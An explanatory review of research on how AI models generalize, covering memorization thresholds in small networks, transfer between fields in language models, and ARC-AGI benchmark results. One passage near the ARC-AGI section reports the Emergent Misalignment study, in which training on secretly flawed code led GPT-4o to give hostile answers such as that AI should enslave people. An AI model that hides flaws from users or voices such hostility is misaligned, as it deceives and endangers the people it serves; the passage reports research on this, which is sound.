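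The researchers traced two circuits, groups of connections that do a particular job. The general circuit finds earlier moments when the visitor was in the current room and counts where they went next. The memorizing circuit combines all the visitor's moves into a summary that identifies one of the visitors from training, then uses what the model has stored about that visitor. When the researchers copied the summary from one visitor's route into the processing of another's, the model predicted the first visitor's habits instead of the second's.

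The general circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of visitors, but memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. With fewer than about 94 visitors, memorizing happens first and the general circuit never forms. At about 94, the result depends on the network's random starting weights. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled this threshold. Telling the network who each visitor was, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold. Both results are what we would expect if the outcome depends on which circuit forms first.

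Between about 94 and 7,000 visitors, the general circuit forms first, but with enough training the memorizing one replaces it. Above about 7,000, Gibson and colleagues think the network doesn't have the capacity to memorize every visitor, so it keeps the general method indefinitely. They extrapolated this number because the replacement takes longer as the number of visitors approaches the limit, and another estimate put it at about 5,000. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had explained a similar threshold by learning speed alone. The later work suggests that speed determines which method forms first, but that whether it lasts depends on capacity.

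If larger models work the same way, making a model bigger without giving it more varied tasks could make it less general. Wurgaft and colleagues found this in their small networks, where wider ones memorized more.

### Narrow skills that need broad training

In the experiments so far, variety helped models with new tasks. It can also help a model learn a single narrow task that it would otherwise never master.

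A wall has 64 switches, and a lamp depends on 16 of them. Flipping any one of the 16 always changes whether the lamp is on. A learner sees many random settings of the switches, each with the state of the lamp, and has to learn to predict the lamp from the switches. Knowing 15 of the 16 doesn't improve its predictions, because the last one still makes the lamp look random. There are about 490 trillion possible sets of 16 switches, compared with 635,376 if the lamp depended on only four.

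Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, gave small networks a problem of this kind. The input has 64 random bits, each 0 or 1, and four control bits that set the task. Each control bit has its own group of four random bits. When only one control bit is on, the network must determine whether its group contains an odd number of 1s. When all four are on, the network must determine whether the 16 bits across the four groups contain an odd number of 1s in total.

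The researchers trained 40 networks only on the 16-bit question, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of that question and the four smaller ones. Of these, 27 learned the 16-bit question within 2 billion examples in total, most of them within 200 million.

A likely explanation is that the networks reused their answers to the smaller questions. If the four groups contain 3, 1, 2 and 4 ones, the answers are odd, odd, even and even. Two odd answers make an even total, so a network that has these four answers can combine them instead of processing all 16 bits at once. Networks with two inner layers learned the large question faster than those with one, as one would expect if the first layer answers the small questions and the second combines the answers.

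Michaud and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the best systems at a narrow job such as coding are usually general. But they call their task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on text from every field. Each extra exercise in their experiment was part of the target skill, so the result gives no reason to think that training on poetry would help a network predict the lamp.

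### Rules whose parts never appeared together

*Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) uses puzzles like small Sudokus to separate several kinds of novelty. Every puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which each row and column must contain the numbers 1 to 6. A "world" adds two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. For example, row 6 may have to equal row 1 with 3 added to each number, starting again at 1 after 6, so 1 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 2.

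They trained models with about a million weights on 500 of these worlds, with 2,000 puzzles from each. Some models received a symbolic description of the extra rules, some received two solved puzzles from the same world, and some received no information about the rules. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles that each kind of model completed without a mistake.

| What was new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
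|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| The combination of rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| A pairing of rules from two groups that training kept apart | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| A rule whose parts had appeared together in other rules | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| A rule with parts that had never appeared together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The models could recombine familiar rules almost perfectly, but only if training had mixed rules of those kinds. In the hardest test, the new rules linked two columns, while the training worlds had linked rows but never columns. In that test, the models did worse with an accurate description of the rule than with no information.

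Gangloff and Hůla think the models relied on the description and so never learned to work out rules from the puzzle itself. When they hid the description in half of the training exercises, accuracy on the hardest test rose from 34.6% to 58.8%. Adding training worlds with other column links also helped a great deal.

A person who understands "row 6 is row 1 plus 3" would probably also understand the same instruction about columns. But that person has seen rows and columns together in many calendars and timetables, while these models had seen only the puzzles. Gangloff and Hůla tested only one type of network and no large language models, so the weakness may not be general. Their result does show that a model can practise every part of a rule and still be unable to use the rule.

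### Familiar and unfamiliar grid puzzles

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles require something similar. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on families of such puzzles. In one family, the rule is to join separate coloured bars into a stack, while the colours, positions and number of bars vary.

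These models had already been through ordinary pretraining, so the researchers did not control everything they had practised. On new puzzles from familiar families, the three models' best scores were 54.4%, 32.8% and 21.1%. On ARC-AGI puzzles, their best scores at any point in training were 3.5%, 2.75% and 2.0%. Training on 193 families instead of 60 raised the best model's score on the same 50 familiar families from 39.3% to 51.6%.

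ARC-AGI puzzles are also harder, so unfamiliarity can't explain the whole drop. Another test mostly avoids this problem by keeping the rules the same and changing only the grid size. After training on small grids, the best model solved 68.5% of small puzzles but only 24.3% of large ones. After training on large grids, it solved 65% of large puzzles and 51.4% of small ones, which suggests that the large puzzles were not much harder in themselves. A model that had fully learned a rule such as stacking the bars should be able to apply it to a larger grid.

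Some tiny networks do much better on ARC-AGI itself. The competition report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and repeatedly improves its answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, reached 50.0% and 8.3% with a simpler design. So a network can solve many of the original puzzles without being large or having read any text.

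However, these networks don't approach a new puzzle as a person would. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that the approach trains a network from scratch on the competition's own tasks. The network also learns a code for each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced these codes with blank or random ones but left the grids unchanged, and accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that each code may work like a key that retrieves a stored program for its puzzle. If so, the network does much of its learning by changing its weights and couldn't solve a new puzzle straight away from the examples in its input.

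Part of the 40% also came from trying many versions of each puzzle. The system recoloured, turned or shifted the grids 1,000 times and took the most common answer. With a single attempt, the score was 29.25%.

### How alike the world's tasks are

In the regression experiments, one short formula works for every shop, so each extra shop pushes training towards the same method. No known formula covers filling teeth, clearing drains and baking bread. Those jobs may share only smaller skills, such as measuring, following instructions and checking for mistakes. A network that practised all three might learn a general method for the shared skills and still need separate practice for the rest.

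The variety in a language model's training is also hard to judge. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide text into tasks or to measure how varied those tasks are. Goddard and colleagues can measure the angle between two regression tasks, but there is no obvious equivalent for a sonnet and a tax return. Raventós and colleagues are still fairly hopeful about language. A moderate number of regression tasks was enough for a vast range of new ones, so they think language models may be able to learn many tasks quite unlike their training text.

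## Experiments on large language models: does training in one field help in others?

To study transfer in large language models, researchers take a pretrained model, train it further in one field, and compare its scores in other fields before and after. If further training only on spreadsheet tasks makes a model better at repairing programs, the model must have learned something useful for both.

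As in the brain-training studies, higher scores can be misleading. Almost any further training might teach a model to finish its answers or put them where the grader checks, which would raise its scores in many fields even if it solved problems no better than before.

In *Does math reasoning improve general LLM capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues compared training models on mathematics by reinforcement learning with training them to imitate worked solutions. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over more widely to other fields, while imitation did more damage to abilities the models already had. Experiments published in 2026 show that the outcome also depends on the model, the grader and the test.

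### From office work to software

Logan Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on 363 office tasks. None of the tasks involved software engineering. A task of this kind would be to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to cancel. The model would have to find the contracts, check how much people use each tool, and notice that one contract renews next week.

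The model succeeded too rarely on its own to learn much by trial and error, so it first imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained with reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each task. Each attempt's score was the share of the task's requirements that it met.

The researchers then tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, where it had to fix problems in realistic software projects. Its success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also rose on two tests of using software tools, from 22.2% to 31.8% on one and from 55.7% to 59.2% on the other.

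The trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in this comparison than the original did. It solved 77 that the original had failed, which implies that it failed about 35 that the original had solved. Random variation in the test is very unlikely to explain this difference, but the result comes from a single training run, and some of the gain may come from imitating Kimi K2.6. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they did not compare their tasks with an equal amount of training on software. The experiment therefore shows that training on office work can help with programming, but not that it is a good way to teach programming.

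### From chat to mathematics

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a much smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts at a time. They separately varied the prompts (competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat) and the grader. The grader was either a check of the final answer or a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how much people would like a response. The reward model is not given the correct answer.

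The table gives some of the scores as percentages. For conversation, the score is how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model, after adjusting for length.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics, answers checked | Mathematics, reward model | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
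| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the harder problems. Training on mathematics with checked answers helped conversation less, raising the conversation score to 29.9, less than half the score achieved by training on chat. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers still scored only 30.3.

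The chat prompts covered many subjects, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may give higher scores to sound reasoning, because people tend to prefer it. Training on chat could therefore improve reasoning that is also useful in mathematics. If that is what happened, the chat training was less narrow than it looks.

A model trained on half mathematics prompts and half chat prompts, with the reward model grading everything, did well at both, scoring 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on conversation.

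### Learning to use a computer

Other researchers have trained models on general computer use. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Daixuan Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a virtual computer with little more than a command line and a file editor. The training tasks were general questions about background documents, which were stored in files that the model had to find by exploring the computer.

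This training helped in every field that Daixuan Cheng and colleagues tested, including mathematics, biomedicine and software engineering. It also helped when the model had to answer without the computer. The researchers think the model had learned to break problems into parts and check its work, and kept doing so in plain text.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models to predict what a computer will do next, such as the error message a program will produce or the screen that will appear after someone taps "Buy Now". The training data included more than 10 million records of interaction in seven kinds of environment. Using this training as a warm-up before ordinary training on tasks improved results on seven benchmarks. The team cites a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which covers only what a capable agent must contain. This experiment adds evidence that practice at prediction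 helps to produce such an agent.

### The same mathematics, opposite results

Ziheng Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, took 48,000 mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled and used them to train two models by reinforcement learning. One was a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and the other was Gemma, a Google model with 12 billion. Both got better at mathematics. In other fields they often moved in opposite directions, as these scores show:

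| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
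| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Qwen had only been pretrained, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so Qwen had more to gain from any training that taught it to answer properly. Qwen scored only 11.8 on questions about a passage, but it could already solve three quarters of a set of competition problems, so it could probably understand the passages.

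Ziheng Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. This raised the smaller Qwen model's score on one year's AIME problems from 14.3 to 63.0, compared with 33.1 after reinforcement learning. But its programming score fell from 29.4 to 18.8, and both models fell to exactly zero on two other tests. A model that had forgotten some facts would still get a few answers right, so a zero probably means the grader couldn't read the answers.

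These results broadly support Huan and colleagues, since imitation did much more damage than reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also make a model worse in other fields, and imitation sometimes transfers better. On graduate-level science, for example, Qwen scored 56.1 after imitation and 47.3 after reinforcement learning.

To explain how the same data can help one task and hurt another, Ziheng Cheng and colleagues suppose that training changes how often a model chooses each of the strategies it already has. With one training problem, their rule for a new problem is

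new chance of a strategy ∝ old chance × (its chance on the training problem after training ÷ its chance there before)^c

Here c measures how much the two problems overlap in the network's internal representation. Each additional training problem multiplies the old chance by another such factor.

Suppose a model uses algebra on the training problem half the time and trial and error the other half, and training raises algebra's share to 90%. On a new problem with c = 1, where the model used to choose algebra 40% of the time, it will now do so 86% of the time. If algebra works on the new problem, the training has transferred. If only trial and error works, the chance of choosing a strategy that can succeed has dropped from 60% to 14%.

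Two models with different starting tendencies can therefore respond differently to the same training. But the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so we can't use it to determine whether training ever adds a new one.

### Learning the parts without learning the whole

If developers could train a model on separate skills and leave it to combine them, they would need far fewer kinds of exercise. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using simple operations on lists and other data structures. A single operation might be to insert 4 after the second number in the list 1, 2, 3. A combined task might be to insert a number, delete another, insert a third, and give only the final list.

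Models that practised single operations got better at them but hardly improved on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, while models that practised such sequences improved at both. The pattern held for models from three families and in a small trial with requests for software tools.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. He and colleagues prove that if a model errs with probability ε on a single operation, its chance of failing a task of T operations is at most T × ε, provided the practice covered the situations that arise in the longer task in the right proportions. With an error rate of 2% and 30 operations, the upper limit is 60%, and the failure rate would be about 45% if the errors were independent. The guarantee is weaker if the longer task leads to situations that were rare during practice. When a task splits into branches that the model must later join, even perfect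 accuracy on single operations does not limit the chance of failing the whole task.

Practice on combined tasks helped with longer sequences and with data arranged in unfamiliar ways. It gave only modest gains when a task needed a skill missing from the training, such as handling several dimensions or working out the required operations from a story about clinic appointments. The small networks that Gangloff and Hůla trained on number grids were similarly weak on rules whose parts had never appeared together in training.

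Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied how models generalize from short tasks to long ones. Their results depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The harness they favour keeps a long document outside the model's input. The model writes small programs that send pieces of the document to fresh copies of itself, so each copy only has to read a short passage.

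With this harness, training on short tasks carried over well to versions of the same task that were 2 to 64 times longer. Without a harness, the same model usually improved much less on the long versions. The harness helps because it splits a long document into many short ones, which the model can already handle.

Transfer to different long tasks was weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested two models on eight benchmarks that were unlike the short training tasks or harder than them. Training raised the average score of an older Qwen model from 15.3 to 22.3 and that of a newer one from 46.1 to 48.5. But the older model had averaged 22.6 without any harness or extra training, so training only brought it back to about the score it had without the harness.

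The researchers raised the newer model's average to 58.5 by training it on practice tasks that another AI system designed. The tasks had the same structure as the benchmarks but different content. This method is useful, but it requires knowing in advance what kind of task the model will face.

They also tested whether this trained model could do tasks in sequence as reliably as it did them separately. They picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in groups of four, so that each answer unlocked the next task. If combining the tasks made them no harder, the model should have finished about 90% of the groups, but it finished 55%. Training it further to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself raised this to 78%.

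### Puzzles that are neither too easy nor too hard

Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *REASONING CORE*, studied which exercises transfer best. They wrote programs that generate 50 kinds of problem, from shortest routes and formal proofs to tracking what each character in a story believes. They then trained a model with 3 billion weights further, replacing a fifth of the ordinary text and conversation with these problems.

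The model scored 41.7 on DROP, a reading test that often involves arithmetic, compared with 33.1 for a model trained without the puzzles. On three other reasoning tests, the gain was between 0.6 and 1.7 points. Two of three other puzzle collections slightly lowered the DROP score, so training on puzzles doesn't always help.

To test whether a model benefits most in other tasks from the puzzles it masters, Sileo and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 360 million weights, separately on each of 95 puzzles from an existing collection. It mastered six and made almost no progress on 45. The puzzles it failed to learn generally did little for its performance on other tasks. Those it partly learned helped most, and those it mastered helped no more than that.

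Mastering an easy puzzle may require little more than learning which few answers are possible. The comparison was between different puzzles, so it doesn't show that a model should stop practising a puzzle halfway. But it does suggest that repeating a task until the score is perfect is a poor way to build general ability. This fits the task-variety threshold in small networks, where more practice on too few tasks led to memorizing.

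For puzzles such as finding a route, Sileo and colleagues also trained some models to write out each step of a correct search procedure and others to give only the answer. Contrary to a common intuition about teaching, the models that gave only the answer did better on other tests. The researchers suggest that getting a feel for the whole problem may be more useful than copying a program's bookkeeping, though they don't claim that worked steps are harmful in general.

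### What the training changes

When training on office tasks makes a model better at repairing programs, the model may have learned a new general skill or picked up better working habits, such as running a test before finishing. It may also have learned to present its answers better, or the training may have drawn out abilities the model already had from pretraining. All of these explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, and some of the studies included controls that help separate them.

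| Explanation | Control | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer formatting | Count badly presented answers separately from bad reasoning | Yin and colleagues |
| Better answer formatting | Check for harm to long answers after training on short ones | Sileo and colleagues |
| Better habits | Compare what the model does before and after training | Ritchie and colleagues |
| Better habits | Remove the tools and see whether the gain remains | Daixuan Cheng and colleagues |
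| Drawing out existing ability | Give the original model many attempts at each problem | Ziheng Cheng and colleagues; Yin and colleagues |
| New general skill | Test tasks that need skills missing from the training | He and colleagues |

Better formatting explains little of the improvement in competition mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that before chat training, the 4-billion-weight model reasoned badly on 26.6% of the problems and reached a correct solution but presented it wrongly on another 1.8%. After training, these figures fell to 20.0% and 0.8%, so better reasoning accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.6-point gain.

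Yin and colleagues repeated some of the training on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Before training, it solved only 32.9% of the short programming problems, while a smaller Qwen model solved 58.5%. After each of four kinds of training, the larger model solved between 84.8% and 90.2%. It was surely no worse at programming than the smaller model to begin with, but it may have been bad at responding to the test's chat-style questions.

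In the puzzle experiments, the largest gain was on DROP, where answers are usually a number or a few words, like the answers to the puzzles. Sileo and colleagues found that the puzzles had not made the model worse at predicting long answers, which rules out a general drift towards short answers. But the model could still have become better at giving a short answer when a question calls for one.

The evidence about habits is more direct. After office training, the share of software tasks on which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model also reread less, and the average number of lines it added to a program fell from 416 to 112. Ritchie and colleagues also describe an office task in which the model had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to store visits. The original model divided the numbers the wrong way round, got rates above 100%, and flagged them as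 strange but continued anyway. The trained model divided the numbers correctly.

These examples are persuasive, but Ritchie and colleagues took them only from tasks that the trained model passed and the original failed. A model that got better at programming for some other reason might also run more tests. One could check this by telling the original model to test its work and measuring how much of the gain appears. The sandbox experiment by Daixuan Cheng and colleagues is a better test in one respect, because the gain persisted without the computer and so can't have come only from knowing which commands to type.

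### Can a model learn what it could never do before?

If training only draws out what a model could already do, the original model should be able to match the trained one by trying many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024.

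On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's single-attempt success rate from 15.7% to 33.5%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 27 and the trained model 25. Yue and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2025, and people often cite it as evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new ability.

The pattern has exceptions. On the problems from 2025, the trained model solved 25 with 1,024 attempts, and the original model solved 23. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

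The test can also be passed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. On multiple-choice questions, that many guesses would almost always include the right answer. To show that the original model had the ability, researchers would have to check its reasoning as well as its answers.

Ziheng Cheng and colleagues did look at the reasoning, by comparing the methods the two versions of Qwen used on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the original. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 attempts used a faster search. Even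 this doesn't show that the method was new, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

Other evidence also suggests that pretraining supplied much of the ability. The chat training in Yin and colleagues' main experiment produced at most 189 million tokens, about one eighty-thousandth of what the K2 Team used for pretraining. Most of the gains in mathematics and programming needed only 1,000 chat prompts. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues raised the mathematics score of a Qwen model built for programming from 26.0 to 41.5 without any further training, by giving it access to a virtual computer. A smaller Qwen model got worse with the same access, so not every model can make good use of a computer.

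The changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model can also be surprisingly simple. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compressed these changes by a factor of nearly 15,000 on average and kept 84% to 97% of the fully trained model's accuracy. The models had some of that accuracy before training, but the compressed versions still did clearly better. A change this small can't contain much new knowledge, but it could contain a useful habit, such as checking an answer. The result therefore doesn't show whether training gave the models better habits or drew out abilities they already had.

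The studies give good evidence that training in one field can improve a model's habits and draw out its existing abilities, but much less evidence that it teaches new general skills. The study by He and colleagues came closest to testing for such a skill, and it showed only modest gains. But the models in these experiments were far smaller than a system such as Kimi K3, and most of the training runs were short. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a model solves.

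New abilities are also hard to distinguish from hidden ones, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text and so could produce any solution. If training turns a method that appears once in a million attempts into one that appears in half of them, most people would say that the model has learned something, since succeeding once in a million tries doesn't count as being able to do a task.

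All these models had finished pretraining before they were trained on narrow exercises. If the further training mostly draws out abilities the models already had and improves their habits, then most of their general ability came from predicting text, and the exercises made it more usable. Experiments that start with a pretrained model can't show whether the same exercises could have produced that ability in a model with random weights.

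### Broad changes in conduct

Training can have broad effects without adding any skill. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. So the change must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions rather than from practice at writing bad code.

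## Tests on unfamiliar problems: the ARC-AGI series

When a language model solves a problem, it may have worked out the answer, or its pretraining text may have contained something very similar. Writing new problems and keeping them secret may not be enough to rule out the second explanation, because a new problem can still be of a familiar kind. An experienced crossword solver, for example, has already seen most of the tricks in a new puzzle.

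Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be unfamiliar in a stronger sense. Each has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one helps little with the next. Solvers need only what *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, or that one shape can be inside another. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which is usually called ARC Prize, keeps the official test puzzles hidden. It also tries the puzzles on members of the public to make sure that some people can solve them.

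### A puzzle with three examples

The first two versions of the test consist of coloured-grid puzzles. In an invented example, the solver sees three pairs of grids. In each pair, the first grid has coloured shapes on a black background, and the second is identical except that one shape has turned grey.

1. A red square of nine cells is at the top, with a blue bar and a green dot below it. The red square turns grey.
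2. A yellow bar of six cells is at the top, with a red bar of three cells below it. The yellow bar turns grey.
3. A small blue bar is at the top, with a large green block below it. The green block turns grey.

After the first pair, the rule could be to turn the red shape, the top shape or the largest shape grey. The second pair rules out the red shape and the third rules out the top one, so the solver should turn the largest shape in the new grid grey. A method that needs thousands of examples of each rule can't learn this one from three pairs.

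According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025. The newer puzzles may require applying several rules in sequence. ARC Prize describes both sets as 100% solvable by people, meaning only that somebody solved each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average person gets 76% of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of ARC-AGI-2.

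### From 20% to 91%

The program that won the first ARC-AGI contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying one combination of hand-written operations after another. The best entry in the 2024 contest reached 53.5% with a neural network that kept training during the test.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained the model on the puzzles ARC Prize publishes for practice. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the o3 model OpenAI later released, which differed from the one tested in December, scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The paper treats scores below 5% as probable noise.

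ARC Prize's yearly contest bars internet access and limits computing power, so entrants can't pass the puzzles to a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026, and three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Commercial models do slightly better, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in ARC Prize's table of results.

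Very different kinds of systems can solve some of these puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. Much of the intelligence behind such a score may come from the people who chose what to build into the program.

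### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small video games. In one game, cd82, the player sees a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner of the screen, with no explanation of what they are for. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The player has to find out by experimenting that the direction the container faces decides which side gets the colour, and that the aim is to reproduce the pattern. The player can then solve the game by turning the container to match the pattern before dipping it.

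Eight of the 11 people who tried the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82 finished all six levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two leading models failed at it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified cd82 as a game about falling sand.

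In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The first level happened to be beatable despite this mistake, but the second required pushing objects into matching shapes, and the model kept clicking. ARC Prize concluded that beating a level can be poor evidence of understanding it.

The screen in every game is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. The games contain no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

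ARC Prize also tried to make the games unlike each other. By its test, two games probably had too much in common if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

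### Counting actions

A patient enough player could finish many games by trying everything, so ARC Prize compares the number of actions with the number that people needed. For each level that the system completes, the score is

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. If *h* is 10, a system that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. A system that takes fewer than *h* actions gets a little extra credit, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as people on those levels, it would score 10%.

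A low score is therefore hard to interpret by itself. A system could get about 7.8% by finishing every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people take, or by playing the first level of each game well and little else.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a misleading figure for people when it says "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%". The human baseline, *h*, comes only from people who completed the level, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two testers had finished. In the records in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on those games. A forum critic, momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between people and AI "basically p-hacking", because squaring the ratio further lowers the score of anyone slower than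 the baseline.

The criticism of the human figure is fair, but even if that figure is 48% rather than 100%, the 0.26% score at launch is still far below it.

The formula does not count the time a model spends thinking or anything it learned before the game began. It measures how efficiently the trained model learns, so a model's need for trillions of tokens of training does not lower its score. Chollet's own definition of intelligence is less clear about when to start counting.

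### Eight months of scores

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch, scoring 0.50% according to the technical report, which ARC Prize revised after making the scoring slightly more lenient. By November, leading models had reached the top of the scale. Unless noted otherwise, the table gives scores on the hidden games, with two kinds of harness (the software around the model).

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
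|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (public games: 13.3%) | public games: 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model wrote out each game's rules in logical form and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. Opus 4.7 had missed this step when it learned what two keys did but didn't work out how to use them.

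More reasoning also lowered the cost. With the standard harness, Astra's highest reasoning setting scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000, while a medium setting scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000. The model took fewer actions when it reasoned more about each one, so it needed fewer calls.

### How much was notekeeping?

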